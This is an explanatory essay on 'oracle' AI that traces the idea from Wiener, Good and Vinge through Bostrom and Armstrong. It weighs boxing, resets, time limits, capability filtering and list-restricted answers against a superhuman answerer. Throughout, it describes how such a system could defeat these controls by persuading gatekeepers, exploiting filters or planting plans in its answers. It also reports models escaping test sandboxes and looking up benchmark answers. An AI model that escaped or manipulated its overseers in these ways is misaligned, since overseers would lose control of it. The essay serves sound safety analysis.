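# Oracle AI: why a system smart enough to be useful may be too smart to control

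## What an oracle AI is and where the worry came from

An oracle AI, or oracle, is an artificial intelligence system intended to affect the world only through its answers to questions. Any further effect comes from people reading those answers and acting on them. Most writing on the subject concerns oracles that reason far better than any person. A medical researcher might ask one for a cancer drug, or a government might ask for a forecast. The idea appeals to people concerned with safety because a machine that only answers questions looks easier to control than one that acts.

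Researchers contrast an oracle with an agent, a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. To shorten a hospital's waiting lists, an agent would book operating theatres and move staff around until the lists were shorter, whereas an oracle would only return text answering a question about how to do it. A chatbot that only returns text comes close to being an oracle. The same model becomes an agent if it is able to run code, send e-mail or spend money, even though it is no more intelligent. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013) contrasts oracles with two kinds of system that act, "genies", which try to carry out their owners' wishes, and "sovereigns", which pursue goals of their own.

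A family investing a pension can illustrate the other basic terms. They know little about funds, so they write to an adviser, who has no access to the account and can affect the money only through his letters. In AI, this arrangement is called a box, meaning physical and software isolation that leaves the oracle one controlled channel to the outside. The family are the overseers, the people who build, question and supervise the oracle. If the adviser earns a commission on certain funds, his goals differ from the family's, and AI researchers would call him misaligned. The box still keeps him out of the account, but the family will move the money themselves on his recommendation. They can still lose it if they cannot tell good advice from bad, and they need an adviser partly because they find that hard to judge.

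### The machine that the 2012 paper assumes

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), a paper by three Oxford researchers in the journal *Minds and Machines*, is the standard treatment of the idea. They start from the view that there is no strong reason to take human intelligence as the upper limit for machines. A system well beyond that level would have great power to steer the future, and its goals might be flawed. Getting the goals right in general had turned out to be much harder than people expected, so they limited themselves to one restricted kind of machine, the oracle, and critically assessed ways of controlling it. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

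They assume a particular design so that they have something definite to analyse. The oracle runs on a single physical substrate, such as one computer, so there is only one place to guard. Its overseers can switch it off or reset it. Its background knowledge sits in a read-only module, which the oracle can consult but not alter, so the overseers can wipe everything else without having to teach it about the world again. Armstrong's companion paper adds that the machine has no physical manipulators and that people interact with it only through text messages.

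Anyone judging a proposal today should treat these as requirements to meet, because current systems meet some better than others. Companies run many copies of a large language model across data centres, rather than one machine in one room. Resetting takes almost no effort, since such a model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless its developers give it a memory. The read-only module fits worst, because a language model's knowledge and reasoning ability are mixed together in the same trained parameters, and nobody can yet separate them cleanly.

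### Wiener, Good and Vinge

The worry is older than the proposal. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed a comfortable belief of the time that machines can produce only what people put into them and must therefore stay under their makers' control. His counterexample was checkers programs, which could already review past games and adjust the weight they gave to each feature of a position. After ten to twenty hours of play and instruction, such a program could beat the person who had written it, although it was still weak in the end game.

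Losing at checkers is harmless, but Wiener was troubled that the programmer no longer understood many of the steps by which the machine reached its results, and that the machine might finish its work before anyone caught up. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot feel where his legs are. An off switch doesn't help someone who lacks the information to know when to press it. The same problem arises with an oracle, whose overseers may have full physical control over it and still not know that its answer is bad.

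Wiener also compared the problem to slavery, which he called self-contradictory as well as cruel. An owner wants a slave who is intelligent enough to help but who also obeys, and Wiener wrote, "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He thought a clever Greek philosopher enslaved to a less intelligent Roman must often have ended up directing his master.

The slave analogy is a weak argument about machines. The Greek had his own interests before he was enslaved, but a machine's goals come from its programming or training, and the analogy gives no reason why those should conflict with its owner's. Wiener gives a better reason a page later with the story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as a payment from the factory where a machine has just killed his son. Wiener warns that the purpose people put into a machine may be only "a colorful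 imitation" of the one they have. On this account, a misstated goal is enough to cause harm if the machine acts too quickly for anyone to interrupt it, even if the machine has no resentment towards its owner.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, was far more hopeful and already used the word "oracle". In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined machines that would take over the hardest problems of science and offer useful political and economic suggestions. He thought there should eventually be only one of these "futuristic oracles", with the United Nations in control of it. He feared that rival machines would come into conflict. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

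*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), his better-known paper, appeared three years later. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

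Good's condition amounts to a request for an oracle that can tell people how to control it. The condition is circular, because the advice deserves trust only if the machine is already docile, and the people receiving it are, by Good's own definition, far less able than the machine. Good remarked that hardly anyone outside science fiction made his point. He suggested that the machine would be worth a "megakeynes", a million times the value to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, which had been estimated at £100 billion or more, though he added that the machine's value might be negative. Even so, the paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building the machine early.

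By the early 1990s Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, had proposed a cautious way to use superhuman machines. He agreed that they were coming and that they posed a threat, but argued that people could restrain them with rules or physical confinement and then examine and use their results safely. Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computing at San Diego State University, disagreed. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, he called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine a person locked in a house with a limited data link to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

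At that ratio, the prisoner can plan for five years in less than three minutes of the masters' time. If a master sleeps on a piece of advice for eight hours, the prisoner has more than nine hundred years to prepare the next one. This is the mild case, because Vinge's prisoner has an ordinary human mind that only runs faster. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight, and he expected a machine with a better kind of mind to differ from people as profoundly as people differ from dogs.

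Vinge argued that confinement fails against a capable machine. He had a different objection to Drexler's other option, building rules into the machine's own mind. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than unrestricted versions, and that competition between people would favour the more dangerous models.

Neither claim comes with a proof, and the prisoner story depends on two things that a designer might be able to leave out of a machine. The prisoner wants to get out, and he remembers what he has tried over all those years. A machine need not want to escape, and if its overseers reset it after every answer, it would have to do all its planning within a single question.

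### Bostrom's case for an oracle, and the objection

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defended the idea in December 2005 on SL4, a mailing list where people argued about superhuman AI. Another member, Michael Wilson, had described an oracle as Bostrom's preferred option. Bostrom (2005) replied in *Re: Passive AI* that this might be too strong, since he had no settled opinion.

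Wilson had been studying ways to build an oracle, which looked to him much easier than any of the designs for a "friendly" AI then coming from Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose plan was to have a machine remake the world according to what humanity would want on fuller reflection. But Wilson thought an oracle would be tremendously dangerous to have around, and his reason has shaped the debate since. If you ask it for any plan of action, he wrote, you allow it to optimise reality "by using you as intermediary". The oracle still acts on the world through the person who carries out its plan, so building one only slightly reduces the difficulty of getting a machine to do what people mean, and does nothing to solve it. Wilson also worried about misuse. He thought that if experts at large could consult an oracle, some fool would soon ask it how to build a self-improving AI for private ends, but that a secret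 oracle in the hands of careful and moral researchers would probably reduce the risk overall.

Bostrom replies that an oracle's goal would be easier to specify than "humanity's extrapolated volition," which is very difficult to define. The oracle's goal might be to find the most accurate answer it can within five seconds, by shuffling electrons in specified circuits and consulting specified sources, and print it on ten pages. If people could also rule out crude disasters, such as a machine that turns the universe into computing hardware in order to answer better, they could ask the oracle for cancer drugs, for advice on building more ambitious AI, or for what would happen if they took various actions. Whoever controls the first powerful AI of any type would have to prevent misuse by deciding who may use it, and someone foolish enough to ask an oracle dangerous questions would presumably otherwise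 have built a dangerous agent.

That last part is a fair answer to the complaint about fools but a much weaker one to the point about the intermediary. Bostrom's sample goal limits the time, circuits and sources the machine can use to produce its answer. Only the ten-page limit applies to what leaves the box, and ten pages are enough for a plan whose consequences the reader cannot foresee. Even the time limit is looser than it sounds, since five seconds at the speed of Vinge's prisoner would allow about fifty-eight days of thought. Asking for predictions instead of plans helps somewhat because people still choose what to do, though they have to base that choice on predictions they take on trust.

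Armstrong later applied the argument from simple goals to politics. His companion paper notes that libertarians, communists, religious groups, neo-Nazis and others would each want to build their own values into a machine that acted freely. But they could all agree that a safe oracle is an AI that stays in its box and answers questions accurately. As he puts it, the difference between Hitler and Gandhi does not matter to the design. He also estimates how hard each machine would be to build from the length of the description it would need. He concludes that a safe general AI is many orders of magnitude harder to build than a safe oracle, though he advises readers not to take the estimate too literally.

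Telling an oracle to answer accurately is probably not enough to avoid giving it values. That instruction determines the response when a question has one right answer, such as whether a given number is prime. But a question about how to reduce poverty has many true answers, and any rule for choosing among them brings back some of the values the oracle was supposed to do without.

Still, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom did not rely on simplicity alone, because they assumed that a useful oracle would be considerably more intelligent than its programmers. Armstrong concludes that naive tricks are unlikely to work on it. The programmers should expect such a machine to have already thought of any test or trap they can think of.

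## The dilemma step by step, and whether the ability must be general

Armstrong warns that an oracle will have thought of every trap its programmers can think of. This assumes that the machine is better than they are at thinking about traps. A machine could forecast the weather far better than any person and still be useless at thinking about traps. Writing the case against oracles as five premises helps show where such assumptions enter.

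1. The questions worth the risk are ones the overseers cannot answer.
2. Whatever answers those questions exceeds the overseers in the relevant skill.
3. That skill carries over to understanding and defeating safeguards, meaning any measures that are supposed to keep the oracle from doing harm.
4. The system has some reason to defeat them.
5. Restrictions that would hold against such a system remove the information that made it useful.

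Vinge's prisoner illustrates premises 2 to 4, and Vinge's complaint about strict rules is close to premise 5.

The premises leave the overseers with two bad outcomes, the horns of the dilemma. In the first, they run a useful oracle and the safeguards fail. This outcome depends on premises 1 to 4: the overseers want answers they cannot find, so they build something more capable than themselves, its capability extends to the safeguards, and it has a reason to use that capability. In the second, the safeguards hold but the oracle is no longer worth running. This outcome depends on premises 1 and 5, because a restriction barely reduces the oracle's usefulness if the overseers could have found the missing information themselves.

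Suppose a hospital asks an oracle for a drug against a cancer that no known compound treats. If the oracle may propose any molecule, the chemists cannot foresee everything the molecule will do in the body, and a misaligned oracle could choose one whose harm the trials would miss. If it may only answer yes or no about compounds on the chemists' list, it has much less opportunity to do harm, but the drug they need is probably one they haven't thought of.

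The argument does not apply to a proposal that makes even one of its premises false, so the quickest way to understand a new proposal is to identify which premise it is meant to make false.

| Kind of proposal | Premise it denies | What its designer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only questions that people could answer with more time or money | 1 | The answers are still worth the risk |
| Give the overseers other AI systems to help them judge answers | 2 | Overseers and helpers together are a match for the oracle |
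| Build an oracle for one field, or remove the dangerous skills from a general one | 3 | The oracle is bad at getting round safeguards and will stay bad at it |
| Reward the oracle only on occasions when nobody reads its answer | 4 | The oracle gains nothing by influencing its readers |
| Build an answerer that has no goals | 4 | Training has not given it goals by accident |
| Isolate the machine and let it pick only from a short list of safe answers | 5 | The choice still tells the overseers something they needed to know |
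| Accept only answers that people or simple software can confirm | 5 | Enough of the valuable questions have answers like that |

A designer who denies premise 2, 3 or 4 is making a claim about the machine, and has to be right about the particular machine that gets built. Denying premise 5 instead requires a claim about the restriction and the questions. If that claim is correct, the oracle can be worth consulting even if it is as brilliant and hostile as anyone fears.

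Most real proposals combine several rows. For example, a finance ministry might want a budget oracle on an isolated computer, with a panel of economists approving each answer. The isolation keeps the machine off the internet, but its advice still gets out, so the ministry is relying on the panel. If the economists can confirm that a budget is sound, the proposal denies premise 5. If they can't evaluate the advice, the panel adds very little. An off switch alone denies none of the five premises, because the overseers would still need to know when to press it.

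The argument is about an oracle that has a reason to get around its safeguards. An oracle without such a reason can still do harm by giving a wrong answer, and people who could not answer the question themselves may not notice the mistake.

### Speed and patience

Anything that answers a question you can't answer must be better than you at something, so Premise 2 sounds almost true by definition. But it may only be faster, because "can't answer" may only mean that you lack the time. Suppose a chemist can assess one compound in ten minutes and has ten million to assess. At eight hours a day and 240 days a year, the job would take nearly 870 years. A program that makes the same assessment a thousand times a second finishes in under three hours. Its assessments are no better than the chemist's, and a firm that hired 870 chemists could get the same results in a year.

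Overseers can partly check a program like this because they know how to do each step. They could redo a hundred of its assessments in about two days, which would expose a program that is often wrong. But if the program were wrong about a single crucial compound, a random sample of a hundred would have only a one in 100,000 chance of including that compound.

Speed alone can be dangerous, since it was the only advantage Vinge's prisoner had. The screening program repeats one fixed calculation, whereas the prisoner can use his extra time to think about anything, including the guards. A general language model that works on a research question for days is more like the prisoner, because it chooses its own intermediate steps and can apply the same reasoning to many subjects. Whether the oracle's advantage is limited to one task therefore matters more to a designer than whether the oracle is faster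 or wiser.

### Oracles for one field

Some machines have an advantage in only one task. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, distinguish the superintelligent oracle that most safety researchers write about from a "domain-specific oracle", which answers questions in one field and is often part of a larger system. Their main example is computer algebra, software that differentiates, integrates and solves equations as a mathematician would on paper. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* counts even a pocket calculator as a narrow superintelligent oracle, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 15*.

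Protein-structure prediction is a better test than calculators, because it gives biologists answers that they could not have reached by hand. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does in the body. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, a system from the AI company DeepMind, predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. In 2020 DeepMind entered it in CASP, a contest to predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median score was about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of the laboratory measurements.

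AlphaFold satisfies premises 1 and 2, since no biologist can work out a protein's shape by thinking about its sequence. But it does not satisfy premise 3, because it has learned nothing about computers, guards or persuasion. It outputs coordinates, and even a perfect ability to predict folding would not help it write a convincing sentence. The dilemma therefore does not hold for every useful oracle.

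The question is how many other fields can have a system like AlphaFold. DeepMind could train it because laboratories had already measured around 170,000 protein structures, which provided questions with known answers. Biologists also knew in advance what form the question and the answer would take. Someone who wants a cancer drug has to work out which protein matters, what a drug should do to it and whether patients could tolerate the result, and AlphaFold does none of this.

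Keep The Future Human, a proposal for developing AI without general intelligence, treats this division of labour as an advantage. The world already has nuclear physicists, biologists and chemists, and the proposal recommends giving them powerful tools instead of building a machine to replace them. It also argues that many designs lie between totally narrow and fully general. This is a serious option for science, although people would still have to do the hard work of deciding what to ask and combining the answers.

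Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a narrow oracle could not answer questions about human affairs. They contrasted an oracle for the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, with one for economics or politics. The first could work without any knowledge of people. They regarded the second as "AI-complete", meaning that it would need full general intelligence.

Their claim is plausible for open questions about policy. A government that asks what will happen if it doubles the tax on petrol wants to know how commuters will travel, whether lorry drivers will block the roads, what carmakers will build, and whether the opposition will promise to repeal the tax. Almost any fact about the country could matter. No one has a record of 170,000 comparable taxes and their results, so a developer could not train a narrow system the way DeepMind trained AlphaFold. But the claim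 is too sweeping if it covers all human questions. Insurers use fairly simple statistics to predict how many drivers will have accidents next year, because next year will probably resemble the last one.

Premise 3 is also strongest for questions about people. To predict how voters will react to the announcement of a tax, a system has to predict how people respond to words. A system that can do this well can also predict how its own readers will respond to different wordings of its answer. The skill has to generalize very little, because predicting a reaction and manipulating a reader draw on the same knowledge.

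An oracle named for one subject is not necessarily narrow. Sarma and Hay suggest that one could extend their term to "cell biology oracles" and "ethics oracles". The first sounds feasible as a narrow system, but an ethics oracle would have to understand nearly everything that people care about. Building a good general oracle also creates a danger that confining the oracle would not remove. According to *Superintelligence 15*'s summary of Bostrom, anyone able to build one could probably build a generally capable AI of another type.

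Even a truly narrow oracle can become dangerous as a component of a larger, more general system, a case Sarma and Hay consider. A bug in a computer algebra program is usually just a nuisance to a mathematician. But a more capable system that has found the bug could use it to produce answers that are hard to verify, in support of a plan its overseers don't know about. A designer who relies on narrowness for safety therefore has to consider everything connected to the oracle.

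### Whether a model's abilities rise together

Few companies now build a separate system for each subject. A designer who wants a biology oracle will probably start with a general language model and ask it only about biology. That limits the questions without making the model any less general. If the model's skill in biology tends to come with skill in everything else, premise 3 is likely to hold.

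Psychologists have studied a similar question in people for over a century. They use "general intelligence" to refer to correlations between abilities, not simply to how many abilities someone has, as Krakauer notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). For example, people with better verbal skills also tend to have better spatial skills and memories. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models* (2024) reports that the average correlation between a wide range of cognitive tests is about 0.45 to 0.50.

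The correlations between AI benchmarks are higher. The research group Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. Epoch also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so the ranking of models on one benchmark predicts their ranking in other categories nearly as well as in its own.

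These figures do not show that AI models have a more unified intelligence than people. Psychologists usually test people of one generation, whereas Epoch's data include models released years apart. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 at almost anything, which raises the correlations, as Epoch acknowledges. Epoch also warns that it has relatively few observations for each pair of benchmarks.

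Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first component captured about half of the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for a test of graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for the hardest tier of an advanced mathematics test. The largest difference between models is therefore that some are better across the board.

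The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Relative to their general level, models that scored high on it were better at operating a computer and doing office work, and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The paper's title includes the word "Claudiness" because the five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the lowest was OpenAI's GPT-5.

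Epoch offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds.

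In the deep world, training an oracle to be superhuman at biology would also make it better at deceiving its overseers, whatever its designers intended. In the contingent world, designers could choose not to train the dangerous skills. Epoch takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents without also producing exceptional mathematical ability. It finds somewhat stronger evidence in the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data, which would be hard to explain if one general ability determined performance at every task.

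Epoch's analysis has two weaknesses as evidence for premise 3. Many models had never taken many of the tests, so Epoch filled the gaps with estimates based on the most similar entries in its data. This probably makes the shared component look somewhat larger than it is. More seriously, the benchmarks with the largest weights cover science, mathematics, programming, games and similar subjects, and none of them measures persuasion, deception or breaking into computers. Epoch did not test the skills needed to defeat safeguards, though it would be surprising if they were the one exception to the pattern.

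High correlations also mean only that a model which beats other models at one task will probably beat them at another. It could still be far above people at the first task and far below them at the second. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so it replaces the single scale with four separate axes of skill. An oracle might therefore be superhuman at biology but still a poor liar. *The Problem*, an essay on AI risk, expects weak AIs to have such a mixture of subhuman and superhuman skills, but strong ones to fall well outside the human range. If so, designers could rely on the gap only for a while, and they would need to keep measuring it.

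People disagree about how many skills a dangerous machine would need. In a discussion of *The bullseye framework*, an essay arguing against AI doom, one side argued that an AI would have to be close to the best in many different areas to conquer the world, and that this is very unlikely because it is so unlikely for a person. The other side replied that a person usually improves in only a few areas from one year to the next, but GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at nearly everything. Epoch's correlations support the reply. An oracle could also do harm with much less ability than world conquest requires, because it might need only one flaw in the software of its box or one reader who believes a bad answer.

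### Cutting one ability out of a general model

Even if abilities tend to come together, a designer can try to remove the dangerous ones. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried this with hacking in October 2026. It planned to publish the trained parameters of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by 4 November for anyone to download, and it did not want the release to extend the frontier of cyber capability. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, but kept the general coding skills.

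Moonshot then compared the released model with a version it had trained without these cuts. The in-house test, described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and succeeds if it can make the program run any code an attacker chooses. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%.

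Cutting the attack material from training doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but about five-sixths of the improvement over the previous model, Kimi K3, remained. Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3% of the tasks, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Further training raised the score by about 57 points with the attack material and about 48 points without it. Over the same period, the model became one of the best at ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

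The result is good evidence that hacking skill is hard to remove from an existing model, but weaker evidence that skill at programming alone would have produced it. Maier comes close to saying that it would, writing that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose and that the ability came along with broad coding data. Yet Maier also reports that Moonshot traced the ability partly to security tasks in the model's reinforcement learning. A filter can also miss things, and the cuts came late. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, which had already learned whatever its own training data contained about attacks.

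Even a large reduction in the score might not have been enough for someone designing a box. British and American government testers had found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 still drew scrutiny in August 2026 because, as Constantin recounts, it had escaped from a test sandbox, a restricted environment for running software, and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Escape depends on the quality of the sandbox as well as on the model, so a model with mediocre hacking skills can get out of a weak one.

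An earlier experiment had a much more encouraging result. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to produce language models that lacked medical ability by removing medical material from the initial training data, so that the models never learned it. They found that removing individual tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads, worked better than removing whole documents. With token filtering, a news story with one medical paragraph can still teach the model about everything else. For their largest models, a filtered model would need about 7,000 times as much computation as an unfiltered one to become as good at medicine. The effect grew with the size of the model.

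Timing may explain much of the difference, since Rathi and Radford filtered from the start and Moonshot filtered a model that already existed. If so, a designer who wants an oracle without some skill should train it from scratch, which is far more expensive than adapting an existing model.

The two skills also differ in how much a model can work out for itself. A model that has never read about a drug cannot deduce its side effects from a question about it. In Moonshot's test, the model is given the source code, the hint and the program, and good reasoning about code can make up for not having been taught how to attack it. Neither experiment separates this explanation from the one about timing. If this explanation is right, filtering would do more to keep an oracle ignorant of its overseers' habits and weaknesses than to stop it from finding a flaw in a safeguard it can inspect.

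Filtering can also make an oracle less useful, depending on the questions it has to answer. A biology oracle could probably do without most of what people have written about politics, advertising and computer security. An oracle for economic policy could not, because much of what its overseers want to ask about is how people think and what persuades them.

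## Isolating the machine and narrowing what it can say

Overseers who want advice about people cannot keep the oracle ignorant of people, so most designs also limit what it can interact with and what it can send out. These limits are supposed to hold even if premise 4 is true and the oracle has a reason to get around them, but they don't change what a misaligned oracle would do if it had the chance.

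### Physical isolation

A designer usually starts by putting the oracle on a computer with no network connection, no radio and no machinery to control, so that people have to carry questions in and answers out. This stops the oracle from copying itself elsewhere, breaking into other computers or writing to anyone except its overseers. Isolation works even if nobody understands how the oracle thinks, a great advantage over safeguards that require people to judge its reasoning.

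Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom advise choosing simpler, more inert precautions because a clever system is less able to exploit them. Suppose a hospital wants to keep its oracle off the internet. It could install a filter that reads every outgoing message and blocks suspicious ones, or it could buy a computer with no network hardware. The filter has to process whatever the oracle sends, so the oracle can probe it for flaws, which it can't do with hardware that isn't there. Human guards are vulnerable for the same reason as the filter, since they have to listen, think and decide.

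The more fresh information an oracle needs, the more usefulness it loses by being isolated. An oracle for pure mathematics loses almost nothing. A finance ministry that wants a forecast of next month's borrowing costs has to bring in today's prices by hand, and it can't rent computing power from a data centre that other customers use. Staff will be tempted to make exceptions when these restrictions become tedious, and each exception weakens the isolation. Three American companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had left test environments, according to Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026). Anyone judging a proposal should therefore consider how staff will maintain the isolation on an ordinary working day, as well as how good the written plan is.

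### Resetting the oracle and limiting its time

Overseers can also restore the oracle to the same starting state after every answer, so it never has the years that Vinge's prisoner had to study his masters. It cannot remember which overseer responds to flattery, or give correct answers for a month to earn trust that it will exploit later.

When the oracle's memory is reset between questions, overseers cannot ask a follow-up without supplying the earlier conversation again, which restores much of the memory that the reset removed. Suppose a ministry asks about petrol tax on Monday, then pastes the answer into a question about bus fares on Tuesday. Monday's answer is now a message from one run of the oracle to the next, and the only people who inspected it could not fully judge it. The ministry could avoid this by fixing all its questions in advance and leaving earlier answers out of them,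 but then it could not follow up on anything surprising.

A reset also doesn't change the oracle's goals. Every run begins with the same trained parameters, so a misaligned oracle is still misaligned after a reset. Identical runs might even arrive at the same plan without communicating, as two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both go and wait under the clock.

Time limits restrict how much an oracle can plan within a single answer. A limit on the number of calculations works better than Bostrom's five-second limit, because faster hardware doesn't loosen it. But it helps only if misleading the reader takes more calculation than answering the question, and for hard questions it probably takes less. An oracle might need a day of reasoning to design a drug but only a few seconds to word a misleading paragraph about it. A limit tight enough to prevent the misleading paragraph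 would also stop the oracle long before it had designed the drug.

### Simulated surroundings

Another option is to hide the real world from the machine. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered running advanced AI systems inside a simulated world, where developers could study their behaviour before deciding whether to give them access to ours. Ideally this world would be "leakproof", with nothing able to get out. Chalmers concluded that such a world is impossible or at least pointless. A system can be useful to people only if it affects them. They have to at least observe it, and observing it lets information out of the simulation.

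His argument applies to any box, simulated or not. A completely sealed oracle would be perfectly safe, but its overseers would learn nothing from it, so they always have to choose how much information to let out and in what form.

Chalmers also wanted to stop information from leaking in. A superhuman system that had read human writing could work out a good deal about human psychology, then behave in whatever way would get the people watching to let it out. Even without that writing, it could find clues in the simulated world people had designed for it. Keeping all of this from an oracle would remove most of its usefulness. A system with no information about the real world could perhaps prove theorems, but it couldn't propose a drug for a disease it knew nothing about. Language models don't meet this condition, since developers train them on enormous amounts of human text.

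Simulating something like the whole of physics would also take a huge amount of computing power, and it would slow down any mind that had to run inside the simulation. Developers could instead use a much simpler physics and run the minds separately. Chalmers remarked that the inhabitants would then look for their brains, fail to find them, and probably conclude that mind and matter are separate.

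He thought a superintelligence that wanted to get out almost certainly would. He still recommended simulated worlds for early systems, including the first to exceed human ability, because he expected the confinement to last at least a while.

### Whether a person can refuse

Chalmers was pessimistic largely because the people outside can open the box, and a superhuman machine might persuade them to. Supporters of boxing often answer that they would refuse. In 2002, Yudkowsky challenged two of them to a game, Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July. He played the AI, his opponent played the gatekeeper, and they talked over a private text chat for at least two hours. Both opponents let him out, although he had offered to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept him in.

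He wrote a full set of rules after the second game. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time, but may resist in any way, even by being illogical or just saying no. The AI player may lie, but may not offer real money or make real threats. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it has provided one, and both then treat the cure as real. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily decides to release the AI. Neither player may reveal anything except the result unless both agree.

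Yudkowsky later played three more games after people began offering him stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the other two, for a total of three wins in five games. Another enthusiast, Tuxedage, reports one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. Tuxedage then lost two more games as the AI. One of these lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words. The fee to play it was $300, with $750 at stake if the AI won.

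These results establish very little, and Yudkowsky himself calls them "strictly anecdotal evidence". He played only a handful of games, and his policy in 2002 was to play only against people who argued for boxing and said they couldn't imagine how an AI would persuade them. The secrecy rule prevents anyone else from judging whether his arguments would work on a trained guard, or whether they worked only because the gatekeepers knew that no machine would really escape. One gatekeeper who let him out later admitted to having been indifferent to the money and mainly curious about his methods, and still supported boxing where it makes sense.

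The games are evidence against the claim that no words could move a person who has resolved to refuse. They also set the AI player a harder task than a real oracle would face. Under Yudkowsky's rules, a gatekeeper who accepts a blueprint for a machine that the AI could use to escape has not yet lost. A real oracle would not need anyone to release it if its readers were willing to build such a machine.

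Controlled experiments provide better evidence about persuasion, though not about whether people would release an AI. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that frontier language models persuaded people more effectively than human persuaders who had money at stake. But people complied less over repeated interactions once they had seen that the AI was unreliable. This is encouraging for overseers who keep a record of their oracle's mistakes, but they can record only the mistakes they discover. Many mistakes will go unnoticed when the overseers could not have answered the questions themselves.

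Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories, with instructions that allowed them to lie. The models could substantially raise or lower people's average belief, and the truth had no consistent advantage. Models arguing against the theories produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations. But people who talked to a model promoting a conspiracy theory found it more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than people who talked to a model arguing against one. An overseer's impression that an oracle is helpful is therefore poor evidence that it is honest.

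Even a small chance of persuasion matters over many conversations. If an oracle had an independent 1% chance of persuading its reader to release it in each conversation, it would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred. Overseers can reduce the danger by making sure no single reader can release the machine, rather than relying on the reader's willpower. The reader could still follow bad advice, so to limit that risk they also have to restrict the answer itself.

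### Choosing from a list

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a "low-bandwidth oracle", which can only choose its answer from a list that its overseers have approved. The paper assumes the worst case, in which the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, gets the largest possible reward for escaping, and has at least one possible output, *e*, that would eventually lead to its release. Under these assumptions, an oracle that can output anything will find and choose *e*.

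The overseers therefore draw up a list *L* of permitted answers that leaves out *e*. The oracle would still prefer *e* but cannot send it. If the overseers want to allow more general answers, they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit anything shorter. The most extreme version allows only "yes" and "no".

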